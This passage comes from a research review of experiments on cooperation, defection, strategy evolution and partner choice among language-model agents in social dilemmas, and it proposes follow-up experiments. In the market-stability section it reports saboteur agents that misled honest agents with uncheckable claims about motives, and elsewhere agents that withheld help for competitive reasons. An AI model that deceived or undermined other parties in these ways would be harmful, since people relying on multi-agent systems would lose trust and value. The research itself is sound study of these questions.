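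| Instruction to maximise own payoff | Cooperates if it sees that this pays | Cooperates if it sees that this pays | Cooperates, even in a one-off game |

Neither of the 2025 studies gave its agents a goal, so instructions cannot explain their results. Instructions could explain some of the defection in CoopEval's one-off games, because an instruction similar to CoopEval's nearly stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from paying when the risk was zero in Huynh and colleagues' collective-risk game.

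The calculation explanation has good support from the shortest histories in the memory experiment. An agent that can't see any past rounds cannot reciprocate, while one that sees the last round can. These are the average cooperation rates of the seven models:

| Game | No history, without reasoning | No history, with reasoning | One round, without reasoning | One round, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
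| Prisoner's dilemma | 97% | 43% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods | 49% | 14% | 75% | 73% |
| Traveler's dilemma | 57% | 31% | 63% | 63% |
| Trust game | 3% | 4% | 60% | 51% |

When agents could see no history, reasoning greatly reduced cooperation in three of the four games. When they could see one round, it made little difference except in the trust game. This is roughly what one would expect if reasoning helped agents tell when cooperation could benefit them. The test is imperfect because the standard prompt told agents that their partners would see their moves, even when nobody could see any history. CoopEval's results with repetition and contracts also fit this explanation.

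The final round of Affonso's ten-round games is another test, because nobody can punish a defection there. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten, as a calculating player might. But Claude Opus 4.6, also a capable reasoner, cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, so a model that can identify the dominant action will not necessarily take it.

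Calculation also fails to explain the harm from long memory, unless the model calculated badly. With 80 visible rounds, reasoning cut Llama-3.3-70B's average payoff in the trust game from 10 points per round to 4.7, although its instructions were to maximise that payoff.

A calculation also requires a goal. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o's reasoning ended with a step about maximising self-interest, although nobody had asked it to do that. That goal most likely came from its training. The large differences between companies' models in Affonso's study also suggest that training matters, but they don't suggest that rewards for task success are responsible.

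*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) offers more direct evidence of a competitive habit. Some of its agents deliberately withheld help, even though they had a cooperative objective and would have lost nothing by helping. Refusing was therefore not a dominant action, and the agents were not following an instruction to be selfish. OpenAI's o3 used words such as "leverage" and "negotiate" 373 times in its private reasoning, but that reasoning may be a justification produced alongside the choice rather than its cause.

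Training can also make reasoning agents more cooperative. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 examples of reasoning about long-term consequences, all from the public goods game. With 80 visible rounds, its cooperation rose from 50% to almost 100% in that game and from 35% to 100% in the trust game, which it had not been trained on. Nearly all of these examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate more than it learned to think ahead. It still reasoned before every move, so reasoning alone does not make an agent defect.

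### An experiment to separate them

Separating the explanations would require varying reasoning, training and instructions independently. A developer could take one model at two points, before and after the stage of training that rewards success at tasks, and run each version with its thinking mode on and off. The prompt would give no goal, tell the agent to maximise its own total, or tell it to maximise the group's total. Each version would play four two-player games:

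- a one-off prisoner's dilemma
- the same game repeated, with an 80% chance of another round
- a one-off game with a fixed fine that makes cooperation the dominant action
- a one-off choice in which helping earns the helper one point and its partner three

The experimenter would set the fine, so skill at negotiating contracts could not affect the result. In the last game, an agent that maximises its own score should help, while one that tries to outscore its partner should refuse.

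If calculation is responsible, turning on thinking should reduce cooperation in the one-off dilemma, but under the fine it should have no effect or increase cooperation. If training is responsible, the later version should defect more even with thinking off, and a competitive habit would lead to refusals in the last game. If instructions are responsible, changing the goal should affect cooperation more than changing the thinking mode or the version.

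The design has 12 combinations of version, thinking mode and goal. With 100 trials of each game, it would take about 19,000 model calls. Using four wordings of every prompt, to check whether the results depend on phrasing, would raise that to about 77,000.

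## Does copying successful agents spread defection?

A population can become more or less cooperative as users copy the agents that earn most, even if every model stays the same. Two simulations from 2026 seem to give opposite results. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, copying made large anonymous groups mostly selfish. In Tewolde and colleagues' simulation, copying under repetition, mediation or contracts raised scores almost to the level of full cooperation. Earlier experiments with small populations also had mixed results, and in some it is unclear whether copying caused the change.

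### Twelve agents and a donor game

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether cooperation could build up over ten generations of agents. Each generation went as follows:

1. Each of 12 agents wrote a one-sentence strategy and received 10 units.
2. In each of 12 rounds, the software paired the agents, and one agent in each pair gave any amount it liked to the other, who received twice that amount. Agents alternated between giving and receiving.
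3. The six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote modified versions for themselves.

The pairings prevented agents from repaying one another directly, so any cooperation had to rest on reputation. Before giving, a donor saw what share of its own units the recipient had last given away, what the recipient's partner in that exchange had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The prompt instructed agents to maximise their own units and did not give the number of rounds.

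Every run used a single model, with five runs per model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents became more generous over the generations, GPT-4o agents became less generous, and Gemini 1.5 Flash agents showed no reliable trend. For example, one GPT-4o agent in the first generation planned to open by giving 20%, and one in the tenth planned to give 6%. One Claude agent in the first generation planned to open by giving 40%, and one in the tenth planned to give 62%.

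Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the average number of units at the end of a game, which makes the gaps between models look larger than the gaps in generosity. If nobody gives anything, everyone finishes with 10 units. If everyone always gives the same share, the averages are

- 10% given: 19 units
- 50% given: 394 units
- 80% given: about 5,400 units
- 100% given: 30,720 units

The charts in Vallinder and Hughes's 2025 conference version reach about 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. A hundredfold difference in units can occur when one population gives most of what it has and another gives about a fifth.

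Cooperation grew in three of the five Claude runs. First-generation agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% on average in those runs, and 44% and 47% in the two where cooperation failed to grow. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation grows only if a population starts with a certain level of generosity. Five runs are weak evidence for such a threshold, because the two failures would be the runs with the least generous first generations one time in ten by chance.

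In another version, donors could spend units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude populations ended up somewhat richer than without this option, and Gemini populations much poorer. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters, but Claude agents did so in only 0.06%, which is too rarely for punishment itself to have had much effect. The threat of punishment may have helped the Claude populations, or their gain may be chance, since their results varied widely between runs.

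### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

*Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, the 2025 study that introduced written strategies, had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each match lasted 1,000 rounds. Twelve agents, each with one of the three attitudes, then played one another in a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations. At each step, the software picked an agent to copy, with probability proportional to its payoff, and the copy replaced a random agent. The process ended when all 12 agents had the same attitude.

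If payoffs made no difference under this procedure, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share, so that share serves as a benchmark.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the tournament with four newer models and ran each simulation 500 times instead of 100. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over when the researchers used their standard prompt. "Errors" means that each action had a 10% chance of being reversed:

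| Model | Equal start | Equal start, errors | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o (2025 study) | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2025 study) | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
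| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |

Copying successful agents usually made aggression less common, because aggressive strategies provoked retaliation. Based on the 2025 payoffs for ChatGPT-4o, an aggressive agent in an evenly mixed population earned about 2.1 points a round, while a cooperative one earned about 2.5. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive, both types earned about 1.94, because cooperators had few others to cooperate with. From that starting point, aggression took over in 66% of runs, almost exactly the rate expected by chance.

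Without errors, an aggressive majority took over less often for GPT-5.4 Mini than for the older ChatGPT-4o, and less often for Claude Sonnet 4.6 than for its predecessor. With errors, the rate for Claude rose from 41% to 60%. Zúñiga Bolívar reports tentative signs that Claude has become more robust to errors, but that comparison measures how often the cooperative attitude took over, averaged over three kinds of prompt.

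When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was prompted to criticise and rewrite its own strategies, the aggressive attitude took over in 23% of runs from an equal start, up from 2%, and in 59% from an aggressive majority, up from 12%. The rewritten aggressive strategies cooperated more and therefore earned more, so a takeover by them was not as bad an outcome as before. The aggressive attitude did better than chance only when there were errors, and only for three combinations of model and prompt, all using Gemini models.

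Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the company behind a model predicts the outcome better than the model's generation. Results from the standard prompt give little support for this. With an equal start and no errors, only Gemini 3.1 Pro stands out, and it differs from Google's other model as much as from other companies' models. The 2026 repetition also changed how plans were turned into code. ChatGPT-4o coded every plan in 2025, but each company's own model did so in 2026, so some of the differences may come from the coding.

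### When rewriting looks like selection

In the donor game, new agents rewrote a survivor's strategy rather than copying it. If Claude tends to make any strategy slightly more generous when rewriting it, generosity will rise over the generations even if generous agents are no more likely to survive.

Let P be the average share given by the whole population, S the average among survivors, and N the average among new agents. Half of each generation is new, so if survivors go on giving as before,

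change = (S − P) + ½ × (N − S)

The first term is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of rewriting. Suppose survivors are no more generous than the rest, so selection has no effect, but new agents always give five percentage points more than the survivors they learned from. Average giving then rises by 2.5 points a generation, from 50% to 72.5% by the tenth.

Vallinder and Hughes recognised this possibility. New agents were often more generous than the survivors in their best Claude run and often less generous in their best GPT-4o run, as we would expect from rewriting bias. There was also some evidence of selection, since generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of the Claude run but only two of the GPT-4o run. The experiment cannot show how much rewriting bias and selection each contributed.

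A neutral condition could isolate the effect of selection by choosing survivors without regard to payoff and keeping everything else the same. Any remaining trend would have to come from rewriting or chance. In the donor game, this condition would also have to hide the scores from new agents, which might otherwise pick out the most successful strategies themselves. A Claude run cost $10.21, so five neutral runs would have cost about $51.

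*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included such a condition. In each run, 20 Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. They differed only in their system prompts (the model's standing instructions), and nobody told them how they earned money. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 per answer. A wrong answer cost 500 in one market, and each token of output cost 1 in another. When an agent went bankrupt, Claude rewrote the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents to create a replacement. In the neutral condition, the software randomly chose which two agents to remove each round and which prompts to rewrite.

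These are the averages over ten runs, from the first round to the last:

| Condition | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Selection probably doesn't account for all of the 57-point rise in accuracy in the first market, because accuracy also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection. The rise in the neutral condition apparently happened because Claude tends to add instructions to work carefully, though with only ten runs it could be chance. The final gap of 27 points between the first market and the neutral condition is better evidence of selection. It may understate the effect, because rewriting had more chances to raise accuracy in the neutral condition, which replaced about 48 agents per run, than in the first market,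 which replaced about 19.

The evidence of selection is strongest where tokens cost money, because accuracy fell there even though rewriting seemed to raise it. Nobody had penalised accuracy, but agents that wrote less were cheaper to run and got more answers wrong, so selection for low cost also lowered accuracy. Selection for cheap or fast assistants could change how cooperative they are in the same way, but this experiment could not test that because its agents worked alone and did not affect each other's earnings.

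The missing control is a much smaller problem for the two studies that opened this section. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, users switched between fixed sets of programs. Random changes of attitude were equally likely in both directions, so without selection about half the users would have been collective on average. In the public goods game, their share ended up below half for both group sizes, so selection worked against them, though only weakly in the small groups. Tewolde and colleagues' models did not rewrite anything between generations either. The conflict between the two results must come from differences between the games.

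### Imitation and shared norms

Agents can also learn from one another during a game. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (AAMAS 2026), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues had agents fish from a shared stock without telling them how their actions affected payoffs. Each round, agents decided how hard to fish and whether to pay to punish another agent. They could see how well some of the others were doing, and they proposed and voted on a shared rule in ordinary language. A run lasted up to 50 rounds but ended early if the stock collapsed or an agent starved.

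The researchers then removed imitation, voting or both for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. Average survival was

- neither: 16.2 rounds
- imitation only: 17.6 rounds
- voting only: 27.1 rounds
- both: about 23 rounds (calculated from the other averages and the overall average of 21.0)

Imitation therefore added little without voting and seems to have done harm when combined with it. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copied short-term winners. In a fishery, an agent that overfishes looks successful until the stock runs out, so payoffs are a poor guide to which behavior to copy. Voting worked especially well among agents that started with selfish norms, which survived for 38.2 rounds with voting alone. It did not help every model, as GPT-4o groups with voting alone lasted only 16.7 rounds.

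The agents in this experiment read about other agents' results and decided what to do, rather than copying strategies exactly. The effect of "imitation" therefore includes anything else a model does with that information. An equivalent neutral condition would show agents the same reports with the payoffs shuffled.

Punishment can make cooperation more successful than defection, so that agents copy cooperation instead. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) used the diner's dilemma, in which people who split a bill equally are tempted to order expensive meals. In one setting, every agent ended up with a "moralist" strategy that chose the cheap meal, but the researchers describe these results as preliminary.

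### Why the results differ

The studies differ on four points that could determine whether copying spreads defection:

| Study | What spreads | Agents per game | Can agents identify one another? | Is cooperation an equilibrium? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes | Rewritten strategies of the top half | 2 | Yes, with records of past giving | Possible through reputation | Depends on the model |
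| *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* and Zúñiga Bolívar | An attitude | 2 | Yes, one opponent per match | Yes, among the three attitudes, without errors | Aggression usually loses |
| Willis and colleagues | A model and an attitude | 4 or 64 | No | Not in the public goods game | Selfishness wins in groups of 64 |
| Tewolde and colleagues, no mechanism | A model | 2 or 3 | Irrelevant in a single round | No | Defection |
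| Tewolde and colleagues, repetition, mediation or contracts | A model | 2 or 3 | Yes, where the mechanism needs it | Yes | Cooperation |
| Gupta and colleagues | Whatever agents infer from others' results | A whole community | Yes, well enough to punish | Not calculated | Imitation alone adds little |
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Rewritten prompts of profitable agents | 1 | No | No dilemma | Agents adapt to the market |

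Zúñiga Bolívar notes the apparent conflict with Willis and colleagues' results and leaves open whether population size or the copying rule explains it. The number of agents in each game is a likelier explanation. Both studies used GPT-5.4 Mini. Its aggressive strategies nearly always lost in two-agent games, while its selfish strategies took over in games with groups of 64.

Copying successful agents would favour a selfish program in the public goods game but not an aggressive one in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, an aggressive GPT-5.4 Mini agent earns about 1.1 points a round against cooperators, who earn 3 with one another. Each cooperator can retaliate against the aggressor and still cooperate with everyone else. In the public goods game, GPT-5.4 Mini's typical collective program keeps contributing as long as half the group does. A typical selfish program in a group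 with 63 of these would defect in three of the 20 rounds without being punished, and would finish with about 43 units while the others finished with about 40. The comparison is imperfect, because "aggressive" and "selfish" are different instructions and the prisoner's dilemma lasts 1,000 rounds, which leaves far more time for retaliation.

In this evidence, the effect of group size is hard to separate from the effect of knowing who defected, because an agent in a pair always knows and the agents in groups of 64 never did. Large groups might do better if members could penalise a defector directly.

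Whether cooperation is an equilibrium explains much of the remaining difference, including the opposite results within CoopEval. But cooperation can fail even when it is an equilibrium. In Willis and colleagues' collective-risk game, it is an equilibrium for exactly half the group to contribute, yet users in groups of 64 did not reach that outcome. This is partly a coordination problem, but copying adds another. At that equilibrium, a contributor who stopped would cause the disaster and earn less. Free-riders still earn more than contributors, though, so a user who compares their payoff with what others currently earn will want to copy a free-rider, even though switching would leave them worse off.

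How quickly copying can go wrong also depends on what is copied. In Willis and colleagues' simulation, a user who copied a successful neighbour got the same model and attitude but drew a new program, so an unusually good program could not spread by itself. A model with a high payoff also may not keep doing well as others copy it. In CoopEval's public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B had the second-highest payoff in the initial mix of models but finished second from the bottom once the mix had changed.

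### An experiment to decide between the readings

The evidence is consistent with three interpretations. Copying successful agents might spread defection in general, it might spread whatever behavior the game rewards, or the apparent trends might come from the way models rewrite strategies. One experiment could test all three.

The experiment would use a population of 128 agents playing a repeated public goods game with strategies written by one model. The researchers would vary whether groups have 4 or 64 members, whether the software fines defectors one unit per round, and whether agents survive according to payoff or at random. The multiplier would be half the group size, so that each contributed unit returned half a unit to the contributor at either group size. After each generation, 64 new agents would read the survivors' strategies, but not their scores, and write their own.

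The comparison that matters is between survival by payoff and survival at random:

| Reading | Effect of survival by payoff, compared with random survival |
|---|---|
| Copying generally spreads defection | Less cooperation, with or without the fine |
| Copying spreads whatever pays | Less cooperation without the fine, more with it |
| Rewriting causes the trend | Little difference, but cooperation changes over time under both |

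If group size affects cooperation independently of incentives, selecting survivors by payoff should reduce cooperation more in groups of 64 than in groups of 4 when there is no fine. The experiment would need about 225,000 model calls, assuming two calls per strategy, 20 rounds of replacement and ten runs of each of the eight conditions. A further condition could replace the automatic fine with one that agents choose whether to impose on named defectors. This would show whether identifying defectors is enough to sustain cooperation when no operator enforces it.

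## Do language-model agents choose partners by their conduct?

Partner choice protects cooperators only if they use it to avoid defectors. RepuNet's agents isolated partners with bad reputations, but their prompts told them what a good reputation was. Few other studies let language models choose partners while showing them how each candidate has behaved, so much of the evidence is indirect.

### Fixed and changing partners

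An agent that treats all partners alike has little reason to choose among them, but people tend to cooperate more with partners they will meet again. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a game that earlier researchers had run with people. Players sat in a ring with two, four or six neighbours each. In every round, a player either gave up 10 points per neighbour to help all of them or helped none. People kept cooperating in a fixed ring when the benefit of help, divided by its cost, was greater than the number of neighbours. Under the same payoffs, their cooperation did not last when they met other players at random.

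GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, cooperating more with random partners than in a fixed ring. This was in populations of eight, with two neighbours each, where the recipient of help gained six times what the helper gave up. GPT-3.5 could not sustain cooperation in the ring either. In populations of 25, GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time whatever the payoffs or the number of neighbours. GPT-4 responded to the ring to some extent, cooperating more when it had few neighbours and the recipient's gain was large relative to the helper's loss.

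The same study also tested how a model responds when defectors replace its cooperating neighbours. An agent began with four cooperating neighbours, and over 25 rounds the researchers replaced three of them with defectors. Claude and GPT-4 cooperated at high rates in the early rounds and almost never at the end. This fall could be a response to the neighbours' conduct, but it could also be an effect of time, because the defectors always arrived late in the game and Han and colleagues also report that models drifted towards random play even among cooperators. Each agent also had to take the same action towards all its neighbours, so it couldn't punish the first defector without punishing the three remaining cooperators.

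*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compared fixed and changing partners for five small open models over 100 rounds. People had cooperated about twice as often with fixed partners, but most of the models did not show this tendency. Gemma 7B came closest, cooperating 93% of the time with a fixed partner and 88% with changing ones. Falcon 7B stayed above 87% in both conditions, and Qwen 2.5 7B always cooperated. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi Mini rising from 28% to 50%.

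These figures leave open whether the models respond to how partners treat them. In this game, an agent gets 3 points whenever its partner cooperates, plus 1 point whenever it defects itself. Qwen always cooperated and finished with 300 points in both conditions, so its partners must have cooperated in all 100 rounds, leaving it no defections to punish. By the same calculation, Phi's partner cooperated in about a third of rounds in the fixed condition, while its changing partners cooperated in about two thirds. This difference may be why Phi cooperated more with changing partners, if its prompt let it see how they played.

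The comparison also changed three things at once. The agent's partners changed, it no longer saw a history with its current opponent, and that opponent had no memory. A better test would keep both players' memory the same and vary only whether they meet again.

Models can learn to distinguish between partners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained the same Qwen model on social dilemmas with Advantage Alignment, a reinforcement-learning method. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the trained agents cooperated with one another and with an agent that always cooperated, and defected against one that always defected. A model of this size can therefore learn to cooperate conditionally, even though Qwen cooperates unconditionally by default.

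### Keeping and dropping neighbours

In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2025), agents could change their neighbours during the game. Eight agents started with $1 each and played 16 rounds. A cooperator paid 5 cents per neighbour, and each neighbour received 10 cents. After each round, the software picked either one of an agent's neighbours, which the agent could keep or drop, or a stranger, which it could add or skip. The agent saw the last action of that neighbour or stranger.

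The researchers used three kinds of starting network. A small-world network has mostly local links and a few shortcuts, a hub network has a few agents with many links, and a random network links pairs by chance. The cooperation rates were:

| Model | Small-world, one model | Hubs, one model | Random, one model | Small-world, mixed | Hubs, mixed | Random, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 100% | 100% | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
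| Llama 3 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 97% | 97% | 87% |
| Gemma 3 | 19% | 47% | 76% | 44% | 53% | 81% |
| Phi-3 | 32% | 40% | 43% | 28% | 31% | 37% |

Every condition allowed agents to change their links, so the study cannot show how rewiring affected cooperation. The link counts do show that the mixed populations did not isolate their worst cooperators, the Phi-3 agents. Each mixed population had two Phi-3 agents and six others. If the six had cut off both Phi-3 agents, at most 16 links could have remained, 15 among the six and one between the Phi-3 agents. The networks ended with averages of about 26, 23 and 20 links, so the Phi-3 agents must have kept averages of at least about 10, 7 and 4 of their 12 possible links to the other six.

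One explanation is that the agents were indifferent to conduct. Another is that they had few chances to cut a particular link and saw only one past action, which for a Phi-3 agent was cooperative about a third of the time. However, populations of Mistral or Llama 3 tended to gain links while populations of Gemma 3 lost them, which suggests that conduct mattered. Comparing how often agents dropped a neighbour that had just defected with how often they dropped one that had just cooperated would settle the matter, but Fardnia and colleagues do not report these rates.

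The random network's higher cooperation has been credited to its structure, but that network also had fewer links. In the mixed populations, agents began with an average of 6.25 neighbours in the small-world network and 2.5 in the random one. A cooperator with six neighbours pays 30 cents a round. If none of them cooperate in return, it runs short of money after three rounds, and the rules force it to defect. Some of the low cooperation in the small-world network may therefore come from agents that could no longer afford to cooperate. Structure could still play a part, since *NetworkGames* (2025) also found that small-world networks made cooperation less stable among agents with assigned personalities.

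The effect of the instructions is harder to explain. Agents cooperated 65% of the time under neutral instructions, 89% when told to maximise their own wealth and 93% when told to maximise society's wealth. The selfish instruction covered link choices as well as the game, so agents given it may have cooperated to keep their neighbours, but they may equally have reacted to the wording itself.

### Personality and popularity

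When agents do not see a record of conduct, they can choose partners by other cues. In *Not Birds of a Feather*, an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 received a task and picked one of six collaborators. The prompt stated that all six had the same model, tools, speed and cost, and differed only in personality. Agents without a personality of their own chose the open-minded candidate in all 30 creative tasks but in only three of 120 other tasks. In most of the remaining 117, they chose the conscientious candidate.

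In the 375 trials, no agent chose the candidate described as "very warm, cooperative, and accommodating", even in the 45 trials where the choosing agent had the same description. If such descriptions accurately identified cooperators, this pattern would mean that cooperators avoid one another. But the tasks offered no chance to defect, so a trustworthy partner had no special value, and the description also said that the candidate was reluctant to disagree. The trials show that a few words can strongly affect which partner an agent chooses, but they do not show whether a record of defection would matter more.

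Agents also use popularity as a cue when choosing partners. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-Induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-Based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, collected more than a million link choices from Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 4 Scout and Claude 3 Haiku in networks that grew to 1,500 members. Each new member saw a random sample of 10 or 50 existing members and linked to two, three or five of them. Agents favoured members who already had many connections. When the prompt also gave a trait such as age, religion or politics, they favoured members like themselves, and religion and politics divided the networks most.

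The prompts contained nothing about conduct, and in some runs the number of connections was the only information about a member, so it was reasonable for agents to use it. In a social dilemma, having many connections would be a useful sign of cooperation if earlier agents had already cut ties with defectors, but it could also lead newcomers to a defector that gained its connections early.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied popularity in a testbed of 100 agents that answered questions or debated. One agent wrote a message to persuade another, and the recipient decided how many tokens, how many rounds of discussion and how much reasoning effort to give the connection. When two types of agent differed only in their model, those with the stronger model usually gained more influence, but assigned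 roles could reverse this. Agents told to explain answers became more influential than agents told to verify them, even when the explainers used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the verifiers used the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. False claims spread further when the less reliable agents were central.

The test itself gave prominent agents part of their advantage. The software was more likely to propose connections with whichever type already had more communication. It also rescaled the recipients' decisions so that every step added the same total, so agents could favour one connection over another but could not reduce the total by turning everyone down. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert used random samples when growing their networks, so their result is better evidence that models themselves prefer popular partners. Neither study gave agents a reason to guard against defection.

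Agents that share a model may also all want the same partner. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated agents that chose freight carriers. In every experiment, under every trust signal tested, their choices concentrated on a single carrier on the first day, before any carrier had a history. Showing agents more candidates raised the average concentration from 0.26 to 0.43. Disclosing the carriers' capacity lowered it by 0.15 and doubled the shippers' surplus. In a dilemma with limited places, hundreds of similar agents could crowd around a few known cooperators and leave most of the others unchosen.

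### Defectors in a market, and the right to leave

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) simulated a market in which agents did have records of their partners' conduct. Eighteen agents using DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or defect by taking the goods and delivering nothing. Each agent's prompt summarised how often each past partner had defected and listed the last five rounds of trade in detail. The researchers added scripted defectors at rounds 51, 101 and 151.

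These are the honest agents' average payoffs, added up over each period of 50 rounds:

| Rules | No defectors | 4 defectors | 8 defectors | 16 defectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changeable links and public reputation scores | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Public reputation scores only | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |

When agents could change their links, honest agents lost almost nothing as defectors arrived, as would be expected if honest agents were dropping defectors. But agents could reject trades under all three sets of rules, so they always had some way to select partners. Even with communication only, honest agents' payoff fell by just 11% when defectors made up nearly half the market. The results therefore compare more selection with less, and payoffs alone do not show which partners the agents chose.

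Ng and Shen also ran each set of rules only once. In a later test with mediation, replacing the scripted defectors with language-model saboteurs raised the honest agents' payoff by 14%. They suggest that the saboteurs supplied extra trade, but if chance can produce a 14% difference, it could also explain the 12% advantage of changeable links over communication only.

An accurate record of conduct is not enough to protect trade between honest agents if saboteurs can persuade them to distrust it. The most effective saboteurs misled agents about what their partners' conduct meant. They cited real trades but added uncheckable claims about motives, such as that a partner was saving its best deals for someone else. They also sent offers designed to waste honest agents' time and goods. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367.

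In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six agents could end a repeated prisoner's dilemma after any round and move to another opponent. When agents played for their own scores, Qwen3 14B cooperated in 22% of choices, Phi-4 in 21% and Cogito 14B in 50%. Agents could leave in every condition, and the paper does not report who left whom. Each agent also had too few rounds in total to complete every match, so it had to leave some early however well its opponents behaved. The prompt hid a new opponent's identity in the first round, so agents that left could not pick a better partner.

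### Switching selection on and off

None of these studies places hundreds of agents in a social dilemma, lets them choose partners in one condition but not in another, and checks each choice against the candidate's record. An experiment that did so could use 256 agents:

- 128 per-round agents, all using the same model
- 64 scripted cooperators, which cooperate 90% of the time
- 64 scripted defectors, which cooperate 10% of the time

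Tewolde reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas, so without the scripted cooperators there might be no partners worth choosing. Because the scripted agents would accept every partner, any pressure to keep a good record would come from the models' own choices.

Each of the 20 rounds would have three steps:

1. The software divides the population at random into groups of eight. Each agent sees the last five moves of the other seven, along with what each of their partners had done just before.
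2. The agent marks each of the seven as acceptable or unacceptable.
3. The software forms pairs, which play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. An agent without a partner gets 1 point, the same as for mutual defection, so refusing a known defector costs nothing.

Three conditions would separate the effect of sorting agents from the effect of expecting others to judge them:

| Condition | What the prompt says about pairing | How the software forms pairs |
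|---|---|---|
| Off | It is random | At random |
| Placebo | It depends on the agents' choices | At random |
| On | It depends on the agents' choices | Only between agents that accept each other |

Each run with selection off or with the placebo would leave as many agents unpaired as the corresponding run with selection on. If cooperation is higher under the placebo than with selection off, agents are cooperating to protect their records because they expect others to read them. Any further rise with selection on comes from the pairing. A per-round agent has only the information in its prompt, so leaving out its earlier partner choices would keep it from detecting that the software had ignored them.

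The main score would be selectivity, the share of scripted cooperators an agent accepts minus the share of scripted defectors it accepts. An agent that ignores conduct scores 0. *Speaking of Opinions* (2026) describes the Out-for-Tat rule, in which two agents break their tie as soon as either defects. A similar rule that refuses anyone whose last move was a defection would score 0.80 in this population. A rule that accepts only agents that cooperated in at least three of their last five moves would score 0.98. A model that scored well below 0.80 would be making poor use of even the latest move.

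The models' own records are harder to judge because a defection may have been a punishment. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge people who helped or refused to help, and the models disagreed about helping someone with a bad reputation. Choices about the 128 model agents should therefore be scored twice, once counting every defection against a candidate and once excusing defections against partners that had just defected.

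The experimenter would also need to track what agents do after choosing a partner. An agent could have a selectivity near 1 because it seeks out cooperators in order to defect against them, as the learning agents of Anastassacos and colleagues did before they began to retaliate.

In half of the runs, each candidate would also have a randomly assigned personality description and popularity figure. Neither would be related to conduct, so any effect on acceptance would show how much irrelevant cues distort selection. Five runs of each version in each condition would need at most 153,600 model calls. A pilot could measure selectivity without simulating a population. Showing a model 1,000 invented lists of seven candidates would yield 7,000 decisions, enough to tell whether the full experiment is worth running with that model.

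## How to estimate what a population would have done otherwise

Suppose 64 assistants share an API and the service becomes unusable one afternoon. The operator may want to know whether a rule, such as a fine for heavy use, would make such failures rarer. A user may want to know how much difference one assistant made. An investigator will want to know what caused the failure on that particular afternoon. Each of them is asking about something that did not happen, but they need different comparisons:

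| Question | Method | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| What does a rule do on average? | Randomised runs | Many populations with the rule and many without it |
| What difference did one agent's conduct make? | Replay with one agent changed | Continuations from one saved point, with and without the change |
| What caused this collapse? | Attribution within a run | Continuations with different agents or steps changed, singly and together |

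The answers need not agree. A fine could prevent most collapses and still have made no difference on the afternoon in question.

### Randomised runs and interference

An experimenter can estimate the average effect of a rule by running many populations, assigning the rule to some of them at random, and comparing average outcomes with and without the rule. Running one large population and applying the rule to half of its agents costs less, but it usually fails because of interference, which occurs when one agent's treatment affects another agent's outcome.

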